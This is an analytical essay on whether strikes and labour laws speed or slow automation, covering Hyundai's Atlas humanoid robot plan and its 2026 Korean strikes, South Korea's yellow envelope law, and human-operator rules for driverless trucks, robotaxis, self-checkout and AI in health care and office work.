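A humanoid robot is shaped roughly like a person, so a factory can use it in spaces built for people. In January 2026 Hyundai Motor Group (2026), which makes Hyundai and Kia cars, announced that it would start using a humanoid robot called Atlas by 2028 at its new plant near Savannah, Georgia. Atlas would first do "sequencing", which means arranging parts in the order the assembly line needs them. Boston Dynamics, an American company that Hyundai took over in 2021, develops Atlas.

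Hyundai's shares rose to record highs on the plan, but its South Korean union, which has nearly 40,000 members, objected within weeks. It warned that "not a single robot" would enter the workplace without its agreement, according to Reuters' *Hyundai Motor's Korean union warns of humanoid robot plan* (2026). It argued that a company has to keep paying a person but not a robot. One estimate put a humanoid's maintenance cost at no more than 14 million won ($9,500) a year, according to The Korea Times' *Hyundai Motor union warns against humanoid robot deployment* (2026). The union also complained about Hyundai's plan to raise the Georgia plant's capacity from under 100,000 vehicles a year to more than 500,000 by 2028, which it took as a sign that Korean production would move abroad.

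### The strikes and the settlement

Annual wage talks began in May, and in June union members voted to authorise a strike. *Hyundai Motor union set to leverage strike against Atlas robot deployment* (Lee, 2026) reported that more than 86% of members were in favour. *Hyundai robot strike* (Stan, 2026) put the figure at 92%, which is probably the share of those who voted.

From 13 July, workers left their shifts early on strike days. On 21 August, both shifts stayed out for all eight hours, the union's first full-day strike in ten years. Each worker struck for 60 hours, and because the plants run two shifts, the production lines lost about 120 hours. Industry sources estimated that Hyundai lost production of 55,200 vehicles and more than 2.3 trillion won ($1.7 billion) in sales, according to The Korea Times' *Hyundai Motor, labor union tentatively reach wage deal* (2026).

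The two sides reached a tentative agreement on 25 August, and members ratified it on 31 August with 62% of the vote, according to Herald Business's *Hyundai Motor wage talks concluded* (2026). More than a fifth of members did not vote, so fewer than half of all members voted for the deal.

| What the union wanted | What it got | Connection with robots |
|---|---|---|
| 149,600 won a month more in base pay | 100,000 won | None stated |
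| A bonus of 30% of last year's net profit | 400% of monthly base pay, 12.7 million won and 15 shares | None stated |
| Retirement at 65 instead of 60 | Only if the law changes | May keep the workforce from shrinking |
| Fixed monthly salaries | Further talks | Would protect income if robots reduce overtime |
| More hiring | 200 production workers in late 2027 and 300 in 2028 | Partly an answer to fears about jobs |
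| Guaranteed jobs and conditions related to AI | Information and a promise to respond to changes together | Direct |

Hyundai promised to share information openly about new businesses and technologies and to work with the union on changes in the industry. In return, the union accepted that robotics and "physical AI", meaning AI that controls machines, were necessary for the company's future. The reported terms include neither a union veto over robots nor a job guarantee. By contrast, the American longshoremen's 2025 contract sends disputes over new technology to binding arbitration.

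The promise of 500 new workers is also modest. Hyundai has cut nearly 10,000 jobs over the past decade, according to *Hyundai autoworkers' union in South Korea imposes sellout contract* (2026), a World Socialist Web Site article that opposed the deal. At that rate, the company would cut about 2,000 jobs in two years, and the new hires would replace only a quarter of them. Hyundai can also hire 500 people while letting a larger number retire.

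The union got Hyundai to drop ten damages claims worth 21.17 billion won ($15 million), according to The Korea Daily's *Hyundai Motor and Union Reach Tentative Wage Agreement After 111 Days* (2026). That makes future strikes, including any over robots, a little less frightening for the union.

### How far the strikes were about robots

In July Hyundai disputed reports that robots had prompted the strikes. It told Ars Technica that the union's demands concerned pay, bonuses and retirement, and that robots in Korean factories were "not part of the current labor-management discussions". Slashdot's *Hyundai Claims Humanoid Robot Plan Is Not Part of Talks* quotes the statement at length. Hyundai added that its humanoid robot plan covered only Georgia so far, and that it would decide about other plants "in dialogue with" their workers.

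This was narrowly accurate, because Hyundai had set no date for using Atlas in Korea. But the union had formally demanded job guarantees related to AI, and one of its negotiators told the Wall Street Journal that the robot plan was a sticking point. *Hyundai Motor wage deal clears hurdle for new vehicle production* (Lee, 2026) also described new technology as one of the main issues that delayed an agreement. When the dispute ended, Hyundai's own announcement included the technology clause.

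Some of the union's other demands make more sense if it expected robots. Pearl (2026), in *A South Korean Labor Union Is in Revolt Over Robots*, suggests that Hyundai might shrink its workforce by not replacing people who retire. If it does, a later retirement age would keep more people on the payroll.

The demand for fixed salaries is more complicated. Hyundai's production workers already receive monthly pay, but their overtime and night-shift allowances depend on the hours they work. *Hyundai's AI-era wage reform faces productivity test* (Lee, 2026) describes a proposal to put these allowances into the fixed salary. At present, a robot that removes ten hours of overtime saves Hyundai ten hours of overtime pay. With a fixed salary, it would save nothing until Hyundai needed fewer people, so Hyundai would have less reason to buy a robot to replace overtime. But Hyundai could no longer cut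 its wage bill by reducing overtime when car sales fell, which might make it more reluctant to hire, as severance pay can.

Robots were a real issue in 2026, but most likely a secondary one. Money alone could probably have caused a strike. Samsung and SK hynix, which make memory chips, had just agreed to very large bonuses, and Hyundai's workers wanted similar treatment. Hyundai's workers had also struck for 16 hours in 2025, before the company announced its plan for Georgia.

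### Whether militancy is speeding up the robots

Hyundai's robot plan came six months before the first stoppage of 2026, so that year's strikes could at most have accelerated it. Many people still took the dispute to show that strikes encourage automation, which is plausible. Carscoops' *The AI Robots Won’t Strike, So Hyundai’s Workers Did It First*, for example, joked that managers with enough humanoids would never have to negotiate with a picket line again.

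The strikes do not seem to have sped up Hyundai's plans for humanoid robots yet. In September, Hyundai fully opened a centre in Georgia where Atlas practises factory work, after a trial that began in June. *Hyundai Motor Group opens robot training center in US* (Lee, 2026) reported that Hyundai still planned to use about 25,000 of the robots at Hyundai and Kia plants over the next few years, a figure it had announced in May. At the end of October, *From Building a Supply Chain to Difficult Tasks* (Kwon, 2026) gave the same dates as in January, with Atlas starting work in the United States in 2028 and moving on to assembly by 2030. Two months is a short time to revise an investment plan, and Hyundai might also be unable to go faster because Atlas is not ready.

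Hyundai's long history of strikes is a more plausible reason for its robot purchases than any strike in 2026, but the timing fits poorly. The union struck in most years between its founding in 1987 and 2018, so executives already knew that it could stop production. But Hyundai bought most of Boston Dynamics in 2021, in the middle of six years without a strike. In April 2025 the group announced that it would buy tens of thousands of Boston Dynamics' robots, and the union did not strike again until that September. Executives may still have had the earlier strikes in mind, but if strikes were the main reason for buying robots, the big decisions would probably have come sooner after them.

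Hyundai at least has a clear reason to avoid stoppages. The base raise costs 1.2 million won a year per worker. Average base pay is about 40 million won, and the union estimates that the settlement adds about as much again, so the raise is only about 1.5% of what a worker costs. The lost sales come to 58 million won per union member. Hyundai saved on parts for the cars it did not build and can make up some of the production later, but even if only a tenth of those sales was lost profit, the strike cost it nearly 6 million won per member, almost five times the annual cost of the raise. This fits Rosenberg's suspicion that employers care more about the "nuisance value" of strikes than about wages.

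However, neither cost applies directly to the first robots, which are meant for Georgia. Korean pay doesn't make an American worker more expensive, and the Korean union can't call a strike by the workers who sequence parts there. If Hyundai wanted Atlas mainly to escape its union, it would make sense to test the robots in Georgia but odd to use them only there.

#### Hyundai also wants to sell robots

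Hyundai wants to sell Atlas to other companies, which gives it another reason to use the robot in its own factories. Its January announcement included plans to rent out robots as a service. Boston Dynamics is talking to potential customers in industries including aerospace, food and logistics. The Korea Daily's *Boston Dynamics Atlas* (2026) reported in November that the robot would get its first real-world test in a semiconductor factory.

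This motive is convincing because Hyundai plans an American factory that can build up to 30,000 robots a year, but expects to use only about 25,000 in its car plants over several years. One year's output could meet that need, so the factory makes little sense unless Hyundai sells most of its robots to others. A carmaker without unions would have the same reason to show customers that its robots work.

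Rivals with very different labour relations are also trying humanoids. Axios' *Hyundai plans 30,000 humanoid robots a year for factories by 2028* (2026) describes tests by BMW in South Carolina and by Mercedes-Benz in Germany, where unions are strong. Tesla, which has kept unions out of its American factories, has its own humanoid, Optimus. In January Korea JoongAng Daily's *Optimus joins Tesla’s line, but Atlas can’t even cross Hyundai’s plant* (2026) presented Hyundai's union as an obstacle that Tesla did not have. These rivals' efforts suggest that Hyundai would probably still have developed Atlas without its history of strikes, perhaps on a similar schedule.

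### Why Georgia comes before Ulsan

According to its chief administrative officer, Hyundai's Georgia plant already has more than 300 robots in general assembly, where workers fit parts such as seats and wiring, compared with about 30 at most plants (Hansen, 2026, *Robots are everywhere in Hyundai's Georgia plant, but they can't do everything*). About 500 people work among the robots, doing jobs such as adjusting seat belts and checking that buttons snap into place.

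Nobody seems to have published a matching figure for Ulsan, the Korean complex where the union is strongest. Even if Ulsan had only 30 robots in each assembly hall, the union would not necessarily be the reason, because Ulsan began making cars in 1968 and Georgia in 2024. Engineers can design a new plant around machines, but in an old one they have to stop a working line to install them. Hyundai's Alabama plant would be a better comparison because it also opened without a union, but in 2005. If Alabama is about as automated as Ulsan, the age of the plants probably explains much of the difference between Ulsan and Georgia. If it is closer to Georgia, the union becomes a more likely explanation.

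Still, a company with several plants can get around a union's veto by starting where the veto does not apply. In Georgia, Hyundai can find out which jobs Atlas does badly, collect the data needed to improve it, and bring down its cost without an agreement with the union in Ulsan. Once the robots work well, each year of delay in Korea costs Hyundai more, and the company has a stronger reason to build its next car model in Georgia instead. A strike in Korea is very costly because Hyundai still builds roughly half of its vehicles there. If that share falls as Georgia grows, the union will have less power when Hyundai asks to bring in Atlas than it had in 2026.

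This is a good reason for the union to seek terms early. Pearl compares doing so to negotiating a surrender before the battle has started, and points out that waiting could work better if humanoids prove disappointing. But if the robots succeed, Hyundai will need the union's agreement less. Next year's talks cover the full collective agreement, so the union can ask for a stronger clause before Atlas starts work in Georgia.

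Hyundai has reasons other than unions to favor Georgia. Cars shipped from Korea face an American tariff of 15%. State and local governments also offered incentives worth an estimated $2.1 billion, and in return Hyundai promised to employ 8,100 people at the site by 2031. It had about 3,800 at the end of 2025. So Hyundai isn't entirely free to replace people in Georgia either, because it has to more than double its workforce there while it brings in the robots.

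For Korean workers, the move abroad may matter more than the robots. If Hyundai builds an extra 400,000 cars a year in Georgia and fewer in Ulsan, jobs in Ulsan could disappear before any Atlas robots arrive. That would resemble the closures that Wang and Young found at American companies with several plants.

### The "yellow envelope" law

South Korea strengthened its unions' legal position while Hyundai was preparing its plan. The Yellow Envelope law passed in August 2025 and took effect in March 2026. It is named after donations that members of the public sent in 2014 to carworkers who owed enormous damages for a strike at SsangYong Motor. The donors used yellow envelopes like the ones that once held cash wages.

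The law makes three main changes. First, a company may have to bargain with its subcontractors' workers if it largely controls their working conditions, as Baker McKenzie's *South Korea* explains. Second, unions can lawfully strike over a wider range of management decisions. Sohn and Flemer's *Beginning March 2026* reports that draft government guidelines required employers to bargain over restructuring and possible closures. Third, the law limits the damages that employers can claim after a strike.

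These changes could speed up automation or slow it down. If strikes become less risky for unions, employers may expect more of them and want machines that cannot strike. But a union that can lawfully strike over restructuring may be better able to delay the machines. Experts quoted in The Korea Times' *‘Yellow envelope law' meets age of robot workers* (2026) said either was possible. The subcontracting rule could matter as much as these effects. Companies can now less easily use subcontractors to avoid bargaining with a union, which leaves robots and foreign factories as the alternatives.

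Employers mostly warned about companies building factories abroad. The head of their federation predicted that overseas investment would rise and jobs would fall, according to Financial News' *Six Economic Organizations Make Last-Minute Appeal Against Yellow Envelope Act* (2025). Investors bid up shares in robot makers when the law passed, and The Korea Times (2025) quoted one as saying, "Robots don’t go on strike". However, two days before the vote, the government had announced that it wanted South Korea to become one of the world's top three producers of humanoid robots within five years, which would have pushed up the same shares.

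*Robot stocks rally as 'Yellow Envelope Bill' fuels automation fears* compared the rally to the rise in ordering-kiosk makers' shares when South Korea began steeply raising its minimum wage in 2017. A later survey found that restaurants in Seoul employed 11.5% fewer sales and serving staff after installing kiosks. This is evidence that kiosks replaced people, but it does not show that restaurants bought them because of the minimum wage.

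Supporters of the law replied that it would prevent disputes. They argued that subcontracted workers had often struck illegally because they had no lawful way to bargain with the company that actually set their conditions. Unions complained that the government's detailed rules weakened the protection the law was meant to give these workers. Hyundai's union argues that companies want robots in order to cut labour costs and raise profits, a motive they would have with or without the law.

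In Hyundai's case, the timing supports the unions' side, because the company promised to buy tens of thousands of robots four months before the law passed. It is too early to judge the law's wider effect. After its first 100 days, many subcontractors' unions had demanded talks but few had got them, according to Hwang (2026), in *S. Korea*, and employers were still disputing whether they had to bargain.

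### South Korea's many robots

People who think militant unions cause automation often cite South Korea, which has both. The International Federation of Robotics counted 1,012 industrial robots for every 10,000 South Korean manufacturing workers in 2023, more than in any other country and about six times the world average.

Much of South Korea's high robot density is due to what it makes. Car and electronics factories use far more robots than most others, and South Korea has a lot of both. Suppose these industries have 100 robots per thousand workers everywhere, and all other industries have 5. A country with 40% of its factory workers in cars and electronics would have 43 robots per thousand, while a country with 10% would have fewer than 15. The first would look about three times as automated, even though factories in the same industry were equally automated in both countries.

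In Presidente's figures, South Korea's car industry is as automated as Japan's, even though Japanese carworkers hardly ever strike. Strikes may still have encouraged Korean carmakers to automate, but Japanese carmakers did so without frequent strikes.

### Figures to watch

By the end of 2028 it should be clear whether Hyundai is using Atlas robots regularly in Georgia, and how many. The effect of strikes will be easier to judge by comparing Hyundai with its rivals. If it gets well ahead of BMW, Toyota and others with more peaceful labour relations, it becomes more likely that strikes sped up its automation, though owning Boston Dynamics would give it a head start anyway.

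The date Atlas enters Ulsan will matter more than the date it enters Georgia, especially when compared with the date it enters Alabama. If the robots reach Alabama years before Ulsan, the union has probably delayed them in Korea. If they reach both at about the same time, either the union's demand for prior agreement has made little difference or Hyundai has paid for the union's consent.

Hyundai could also avoid the question by building fewer cars in Korea. Korea's share of production, now about half, will therefore be important to follow, as will the number of production workers there after accounting for both retirements and hires.

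Testing whether the yellow envelope law is hastening automation requires comparing industries that relied heavily on subcontractors before March 2026, such as shipbuilding, with industries that relied on them much less. If the law is having this effect, growth in robot purchases in the first group should rise relative to growth in the second after that date.

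## Laws that protect workers or require a human operator

South Korea's yellow envelope law affects automation indirectly, by changing what unions can do. Other laws directly change what employers pay for workers or machines, but only some of them give employers a reason to automate.

A labour-cost mandate, such as a minimum wage or required health insurance, makes people more expensive to employ. A human-operator requirement prevents a machine from saving labour, because the employer still has to pay for a person. A law can also impose a duty on people who work with AI but not on AI that works alone, which lowers the relative cost of using AI without people.

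Suppose an insurance company spends $16 to process a claim when an employee works with AI, with $12 going to the employee's time and $4 to the software. AI alone costs $18 because its mistakes are more expensive, so the company keeps the employee. Then a new law requires a $4 review of every claim that an employee handles with AI. This raises the cost of those claims to $20, and the company switches to AI alone. If the law had required the same review for all claims, AI alone would have cost $22 and the company would have kept the employee.

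| Rule | Employee using AI | AI alone | Cheaper |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | $16 | $18 | Employee using AI |
| Mandate that raises labour costs by 10% | $17.20 | $18 | Employee using AI |
| Mandate that raises labour costs by 25% | $19 | $18 | AI alone |
| $4 review of joint work only | $20 | $18 | AI alone |
| $4 review of both | $20 | $22 | Employee using AI |
| $4 review of AI alone | $16 | $22 | Employee using AI |
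| An employee must be present throughout | $16 | $30 | Employee using AI |

The review of joint work changes the company's choice only because it costs more than the $2 gap between the two methods. The change also depends on AI being able to do the job alone. If it can't, the company might go back to having employees settle claims without AI, as long as that costs less than $20.

Laws that regulate how employers use AI to manage people can unintentionally favour full automation. In September 2026, California's governor, Gavin Newsom, signed seven of nine AI bills that unions wanted, including limits on using AI to fire people (Johnson, *On AI, Newsom gives labor most of what it demanded*, 2026). Bills in other states would require employers to tell workers about decisions made by algorithm and let them request a human review (PYMNTS, *States Move to Regulate Workplace Tech as Automation,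 Monitoring Spread Across Sectors*, 2025). A warehouse that uses software to supervise its packers would have to comply with such laws unless it replaced all its workers with robots. Complying probably costs little compared with wages, though, so it would affect the decision to automate only where that decision was already close.

### Estlund on the cost of employing people

Cynthia Estlund, a law professor at New York University, argues that employment law in general encourages firms to use machines instead of workers. She calls automation "the ultimate exit strategy from the costs of employing people". A firm that uses a robot avoids the predictable costs that the law adds, such as payroll taxes, overtime pay and health insurance, and risks such as discrimination suits by employees.

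Firms have long avoided some of the same costs by outsourcing work to contractors. Reformers have tried to make these firms legally responsible for their contractors' workers. Estlund supports the aim but points out that this does nothing to stop firms from automating and may encourage them to. If Uber had to treat its drivers as employees, for example, it would have slightly more reason to want self-driving cars.

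She thinks the effect is strongest for the lowest-paid workers. When a law requires a new benefit, an employer can often recover the cost by giving smaller raises, but it can't cut pay below the minimum wage. This weakens an argument in City Journal's *“Pro-Worker AI” Means Deregulation*, which uses the example of a New York paralegal earning $80,000 a year. According to the magazine, required benefits and taxes raise the cost of employing her by about 40%, to $112,000, while Harvey, an AI tool for lawyers, costs $14,400 per lawyer. Employing her then costs as much as Harvey for almost eight lawyers, rather than the five or six her salary alone would cover. But her salary is well above the minimum, so without the required benefits she would probably earn more, and the firm would save much less than $32,000.

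City Journal proposes letting workers give up benefits such as paid sick leave to compete with AI. Estlund would keep the protections but move some of their costs off the employer. If general taxes paid for health insurance, workers would still have it, but employers would not pay more for it each time they hired someone. This can't work for every protection, because only the employer can make a workplace safe or stop its managers from discriminating. And if the government raised the money by taxing wages, some of the cost would return to the price of labour.

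The economists Daron Acemoglu, David Autor and Simon Johnson propose taxing the hiring and training of workers at the same marginal rate as investment in equipment or software, according to City Journal. The tax could still be high, but it would no longer favour machines. Reviewing every insurance claim, whether or not an employee handled it, similarly treats workers and machines alike.

In her 2023 essay *Losing Leverage*, Estlund considers restricting firms' ability to replace their employees, mainly through job security laws and works councils. She argues that an employer that can easily replace workers has more power over them, even if it never does so. Job security would reduce that power, but the studies of dismissal law and robots leave its effect on automation uncertain.

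None of this shows how much employment law speeds up automation. Estlund writes only that it makes firms "marginally more likely" to choose machines. The effect is best measured for minimum wages, which seem to lead factories to adopt robots somewhat sooner but had no visible effect on McDonald's use of kiosks.

### The campaign for drivers in driverless trucks

The Teamsters union, which represents many American truck drivers, has campaigned for laws requiring a human operator in self-driving trucks. Drivers account for much of the cost of moving freight, so a self-driving truck that still needs one saves very little.

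In 2023 the union sponsored a California bill to require safety drivers in heavy self-driving trucks for at least five years (Los Angeles Times, *Newsom kills driverless truck safety bill, says he trusts the DMV*, 2023). The bill passed the state senate 36 to 2 and the assembly 69 to 4 (Transport Topics, *Newsom Vetoes Bill Requiring Human in Autonomous Trucks*). Governor Newsom vetoed it after his own business office warned that it would push companies out of the state (Fortune, 2023). He vetoed a nearly identical bill in 2024.

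Colorado's governor vetoed a bill to ban driverless trucks in 2025, although it had passed both chambers by more than three to one, according to Safety+Health's *Colorado governor vetoes bill banning driverless trucks*. He argued that the bill could hold back technology that might make roads safer.

But even after Newsom's vetoes, California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) continued to prohibit driverless trucks on the state's roads. FreightWaves' *Governor vetoes autonomous trucking ban in California* noted in 2023 that heavy trucks would still need human safety drivers. The DMV did not lift the prohibition until 28 April 2026. Under the rules in California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026), a company must test its heavy trucks for 500,000 miles with a safety driver and another 500,000 without one before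 it can apply to use them commercially.

Five trucks each driving 100,000 miles a year would need two years to complete both phases if they had to drive all the miles in California. Aurora and Kodiak got the first permits in August 2026. Kodiak began with a handful of trucks, mostly near its office in Mountain View (Popa, 2026, *California's first self-driving trucks are already testing*).

The Teamsters had sued the DMV days earlier, asking a court to repeal the rules. They argue that the DMV did not properly study the economic effects or the risk to other road users. The union says about 400,000 people could eventually lose their jobs (Bonk, 2026, *The California Teamsters union is suing the state over self-driving trucks*). If the suit succeeds, the old prohibition may return.

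A DMV rule that was already in force, rather than any of the Teamsters' bills, kept driverless trucks out of California. According to the California DMV, changing the rule took from August 2024 to April 2026, and the department revised its proposals several times. Union pressure may have slowed the process, but a regulator worried about 40-ton trucks would have been cautious anyway.

### Driverless taxis in Minneapolis

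A proposed ordinance in Minneapolis would have required each robotaxi to carry a "safety monitor", a licensed driver who could take over the steering and brakes and would earn at least the minimum wage. *Americans are so concerned about autonomous vehicles that Minneapolis is considering requiring drivers* (Rogelberg, 2026) describes the proposal and reports that Waymo, a driverless taxi company owned by Google's parent, had about 4,000 vehicles in 15 cities by September 2026, up from 700 vehicles in early 2025.

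Waymo called this a "de facto ban", which fairly describes the economics, because a taxi company that has to employ a driver has little reason to pay for a self-driving car as well. Supporters wanted to protect thousands of drivers' jobs, and a ban would have done that.

The council approved the ordinance on 1 October 2026, and Mayor Jacob Frey promptly vetoed it (Longworth, 2026, *Minneapolis Mayor on robotaxi regulation veto*). Two weeks later, the council voted 7–5 in favor of overriding the veto, two short of the nine votes it needed (MPR News, 2026, *Minneapolis City Council fails to override mayoral veto of autonomous rideshare rules*; CBS News, *Minneapolis City Council fails to override mayor's veto on driverless vehicle ordinance*). Supporters promised to try again. Waymo was still only testing in the city, with people behind the wheel.

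California's SB 1246, which Newsom signed in September 2026, covers companies that run vehicles with nobody inside and takes effect in July 2028. According to the text in GovBuddy's *SB 1246* (2026), remote drivers must be in the United States and hold a licence valid in California. The company must have enough remote staff to respond immediately to every request for help, and must send a technician at once after a crash.

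These duties make full autonomy more expensive without affecting taxis that have drivers. A review duty that applies only to joint work has the opposite effect. An earlier version would have gone further by setting a minimum ratio of remote staff to robotaxis, according to an analysis by the California Senate Judiciary Committee. GovBuddy's summary puts the ratio at one worker for every three taxis. If a remote worker cost $30 an hour, that would have added $10 an hour to the cost of each taxi, a third of the cost of putting the same worker inside it.

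The signed version appears to have dropped the ratio. Under a fixed ratio, a company with 300 taxis on the road would need 100 remote workers even if the taxis almost never needed help. Under the signed law, the company still saves money by making its cars more reliable, because they then need fewer remote workers.

| Place and year | Rule | Status in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| California, 2023 | Safety drivers in heavy self-driving trucks for at least five years | Governor vetoed it |
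| California, 2024 | Nearly the same | Governor vetoed it |
| Colorado, 2025 | A person aboard every self-driving truck | Governor vetoed it |
| California, 2026 | Testing requirements in place of the prohibition on driverless trucks | In force, but the Teamsters are suing |
| California, 2026 | Duties on companies that run driverless vehicles | Starts in July 2028 |
| Minneapolis, 2026 | A safety monitor in every robotaxi | Mayor vetoed it, and the override failed |

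Opponents of driverless vehicles have had more success keeping old restrictions than winning new ones. All four proposals in the table to require a human operator passed a legislature or council and then failed, but California's older ban on driverless trucks lasted until 2026. In New York, Governor Kathy Hochul withdrew a proposal in February 2026 to expand driverless vehicles beyond New York City, and unions are still trying to stop their spread. The dispute is just beginning elsewhere, including in Cambridge, Massachusetts, where drivers' unions rallied against Waymo in October (Petersen 2026, *Drivers’ unions rally against Waymo*).

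### Whether any rule brought driverless vehicles forward

Of the laws in this section, California's prohibition on heavy driverless trucks is the most likely to have sped up automation, though it may have done so in Texas. Many Californian companies tested their heaviest trucks in states such as Texas because they had no clear way to get permission at home, according to Carrier Atlas. Aurora had begun hauling goods without drivers on Texas freeways by August 2025 (Melendez and Guerrero, *Self-driving trucks transport goods on Texas freeways in expansion push*, 2025). Kodiak said in September 2026 that it was on track to start driverless long-haul service by the end of the year (Heavy Duty Trucking, *Kodiak*, 2026).

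If California had let these companies test at home, they might have divided their trucks and engineers between the two states and taken longer to get ready for Texas. But Texas has permissive rules and a lot of long-distance freight, so they might well have started there anyway. There seems to be no published evidence that any company launched earlier in Texas because it couldn't test in California.

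A local rule could also change which city gets robotaxis first. Suppose Waymo can build enough cars to enter one new city every three months, and Minneapolis is next on its list. If Minneapolis requires a safety monitor, Waymo can send the cars to the following city, which then gets them three months early. Resistance in Minneapolis would have sped up automation in the other city, but the country would have the same number of robotaxis as before.

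But if many places adopted the same rule, companies would have fewer roads on which to earn back the cost of developing the technology, and would probably invest less in it. Even a ban in California alone might have had some of this effect, because the state is such a large market.

Requiring a human operator slows the use of the technology more than its development. A company can keep testing with a safety driver on board, improve its software and remove the driver when the rule changes. The California prohibition and the Minneapolis proposal would both have delayed adoption much more than development.

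Neither rule makes existing drivers more expensive, so neither gives companies the usual reason to replace them sooner. Laws that raise drivers' pay are more likely to give companies that reason. Unions could therefore speed up the arrival of robotaxis by winning better pay in a city where driverless cars are legal, while a human-operator requirement in the same city would prevent companies from running robotaxis there.

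### Self-checkout in Long Beach

Long Beach, California, has limited self-checkout machines in shops since 2025 because of fears that the machines would eliminate retail jobs, PYMNTS reported. Shops could have responded by hiring cashiers, by removing the machines and letting queues grow, or by paying for more supervision. Nobody seems to have published a count of how many did each, so it is unclear whether the ordinance saved any jobs.

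An employer's response to a staffing rule is hard to predict because it can depend on the exact ratio the rule sets. Suppose a supermarket has six self-checkout machines that do the work of three cashiers, and one employee watches all six. Each employee costs $25 an hour, so the machines save $50 an hour before their own cost. If the city requires one employee for every three machines, the supermarket needs two and still saves $25 an hour, so it would probably keep the machines and hire one more person. If the city requires one employee for every two machines, the supermarket needs three and saves nothing, so it would do better to remove the machines. Removing them would create no more jobs than keeping them, unless the supermarket also opened more staffed tills.

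Like California's duties on driverless vehicles, such a limit raises the cost of using the machines but not of employing cashiers, so it should not encourage shops to buy more self-checkout machines. It might encourage them to find technology the ordinance does not cover, such as an app that lets customers scan goods as they shop. Comparing branches of the same supermarket chain in Long Beach and neighbouring cities, before and after the ordinance, could show whether shops made this switch.

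### AI in therapy, nursing and school counselling

Some states require a human operator for some work that already needs a licence. PYMNTS reported that Illinois prohibits replacing mental health workers with AI and that Nevada has banned AI in school counselling. These laws should slow automation if regulators enforce them, because they apply to clinics and schools however cheap AI becomes.

But these laws cannot stop people from using AI instead of going to the clinic. Someone who can't afford a therapist, or who faces a two-month wait, may ask a general-purpose chatbot for advice. If the law also makes it slow or expensive for licensed therapists to use AI, it prevents them from seeing more patients and leaves more people relying on chatbots. This is the same problem as with the $4 review, except that the patient makes the choice instead of an employer. No study seems to have tested whether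 this has happened in Illinois or Nevada.

Weaker laws in Oregon and California stop companies from advertising AI chatbots as licensed nurses. A hospital could still use a chatbot to answer questions that a nurse used to answer, as long as nobody called it a nurse. The laws therefore probably save few nurses' jobs, though they may protect patients from deception.

A 2024 California law also bars health insurers from using AI alone to deny medical benefits. Insurers can still automate approvals completely. If a human review costs $20, an insurer has a small reason to approve a disputed $15 claim instead of paying someone to reject it. That would benefit patients, but the law wouldn't protect the employees who used to approve claims.

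The effect on jobs also depends on how much the law requires the human to do. If a doctor must read the patient's file for ten minutes before rejecting a claim, the insurer needs six times as many doctors' hours as it would if the doctor could look at a summary for 100 seconds. A law that allowed the summary would leave a person formally in charge while automating most of the work.

Unions regard California's newest laws as incomplete too. Newsom signed limits on AI in patient care in September 2026, but he vetoed two other bills to protect health workers. Lorena Gonzalez, president of the state's labour federation, told Johnson that unions still needed to "demand human oversight" of AI in health care. The 2026 laws are too recent to have had a measurable effect on hospitals' use of AI.

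### Hurrying to automate before a rule begins

A firm that expects a restriction might deploy machines while it still can. This makes sense mainly if the new rule exempts machines already in use.

Suppose a shop can buy a machine for $30,000 that saves $15,000 a year, so it would take two years to recover the cost. A law banning such machines will take effect in one year. If the ban includes machines already in use, the shop would lose $15,000 by buying one now, so the law slows automation even before it takes effect. If the law exempts machines bought before the deadline, the shop has a good reason to buy one in time, perhaps even if it had planned to wait for a cheaper model.

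Robotaxis are easier to move than shop equipment, so Waymo would have risked less by launching in Minneapolis before October 2027, when the proposed ordinance would have taken effect. It could have carried passengers for a year and then sent the cars to another city. It might also have hoped that residents who liked the service would oppose the ordinance. But it had carried no paying passengers there when the override failed in October 2026. This is weak evidence against a rush to launch before the ordinance, because the proposal had been public for only about a month and Waymo may not have been ready for a Minnesota winter.

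California's new requirements for driverless vehicles will apply to companies with existing permits, so launching before July 2028 won't exempt them. Kodiak put trucks on California roads soon after the Teamsters sued to repeal the rules that allowed them, but it had wanted to test in its home state for years, and the date depended on when the DMV granted its permit.

There seems to be no documented case in any of these industries of a firm automating before a rule took effect in order to avoid it. Such cases may exist, since a firm would have little reason to announce its motive. If firms do this, the evidence should appear under laws that exempt existing machines, as a jump in purchases between the vote and the deadline and a sharp fall afterwards.

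## Unions and AI in office and creative work

An office can start using AI within days by paying for a subscription, whereas a supermarket that wants self-checkout has to buy the machines and find room for them. The software may be able to do some of the strikers' jobs during the strike itself. The self-acting mule was not ready until long after the strike that prompted it.

### What is different about software

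Large American companies mostly treat AI as a running cost. *AI Adoption in S&P 500 Firms* (2026) found no significant link between how far a company had adopted AI and its capital spending. Fewer than half a dozen companies account for the technology industry's huge capital spending, and the companies that use their models buy a service. Trying AI this way costs little because a company can cancel the service if the results disappoint.

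Hold-up is also a weaker reason to automate in an insurance office than in a car factory, because an office that rents its equipment has sunk little money into it. Its managers might still want AI because clerks are expensive or might strike. Hold-up matters more in film-making, because a studio that has shot half a film cannot get its money back if the actors walk out.

The subscription is only part of the cost. Someone has to connect the software to the company's records, decide which cases it may handle and catch its mistakes. Errors can make AI alone more expensive than an employee who uses it, as with the insurance claims. Companies in the early stages of integrating AI were 1% to 3% less profitable than companies without it, while those that had embedded it deeply were about 6% more profitable. Profitable companies may find it easier to adopt AI thoroughly, but the same pattern would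 appear if integration costs money before it pays off. Only 5.7% of companies had adopted AI deeply by 2025, up from 1% in 2022.

Companies that have already invested more in their organisation seem more likely to adopt AI. *How Organizations Use AI* (2026) compares American public companies that bought the business version of ChatGPT with those that did not. Companies with twice the accumulated administrative and selling costs per employee, a rough measure of investment in the organisation, were about 1.4 percentage points more likely to adopt it in a given year. When technology companies and others that do a lot of research were excluded, the link was half as strong and no longer statistically significant.

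The software also needs a lot of information that employees know but haven't written down, such as which customers get an exception to the rules. A company can normally ask employees for this information, but it can't rely on their help during a strike, so AI may be hardest to install when an employer most wants it.

### Boston University's suggestion

Graduate workers at Boston University, who teach and lead discussions, went on strike in spring 2024. According to New Labor Forum's *How the U.S. Labor Movement Is Confronting AI*, Stan Sclaroff, the dean of arts and sciences, emailed professors with ideas for keeping their courses going. He suggested that they combine discussion sections, set different assignments, or use tools such as ChatGPT to give feedback and run discussions of the readings.

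The graduate workers' union said it was "extremely disappointed", and some professors protested too. The university soon backtracked. It said that neither it nor the dean believed AI could replace teaching assistants, and called the claim that it planned to replace them "patently false".

The technology the dean suggested as a substitute for the strikers already existed. But nobody seems to have reported how many professors followed his advice, or whether the results were any good. Combining discussion sections would also have weakened the strike, without any technology.

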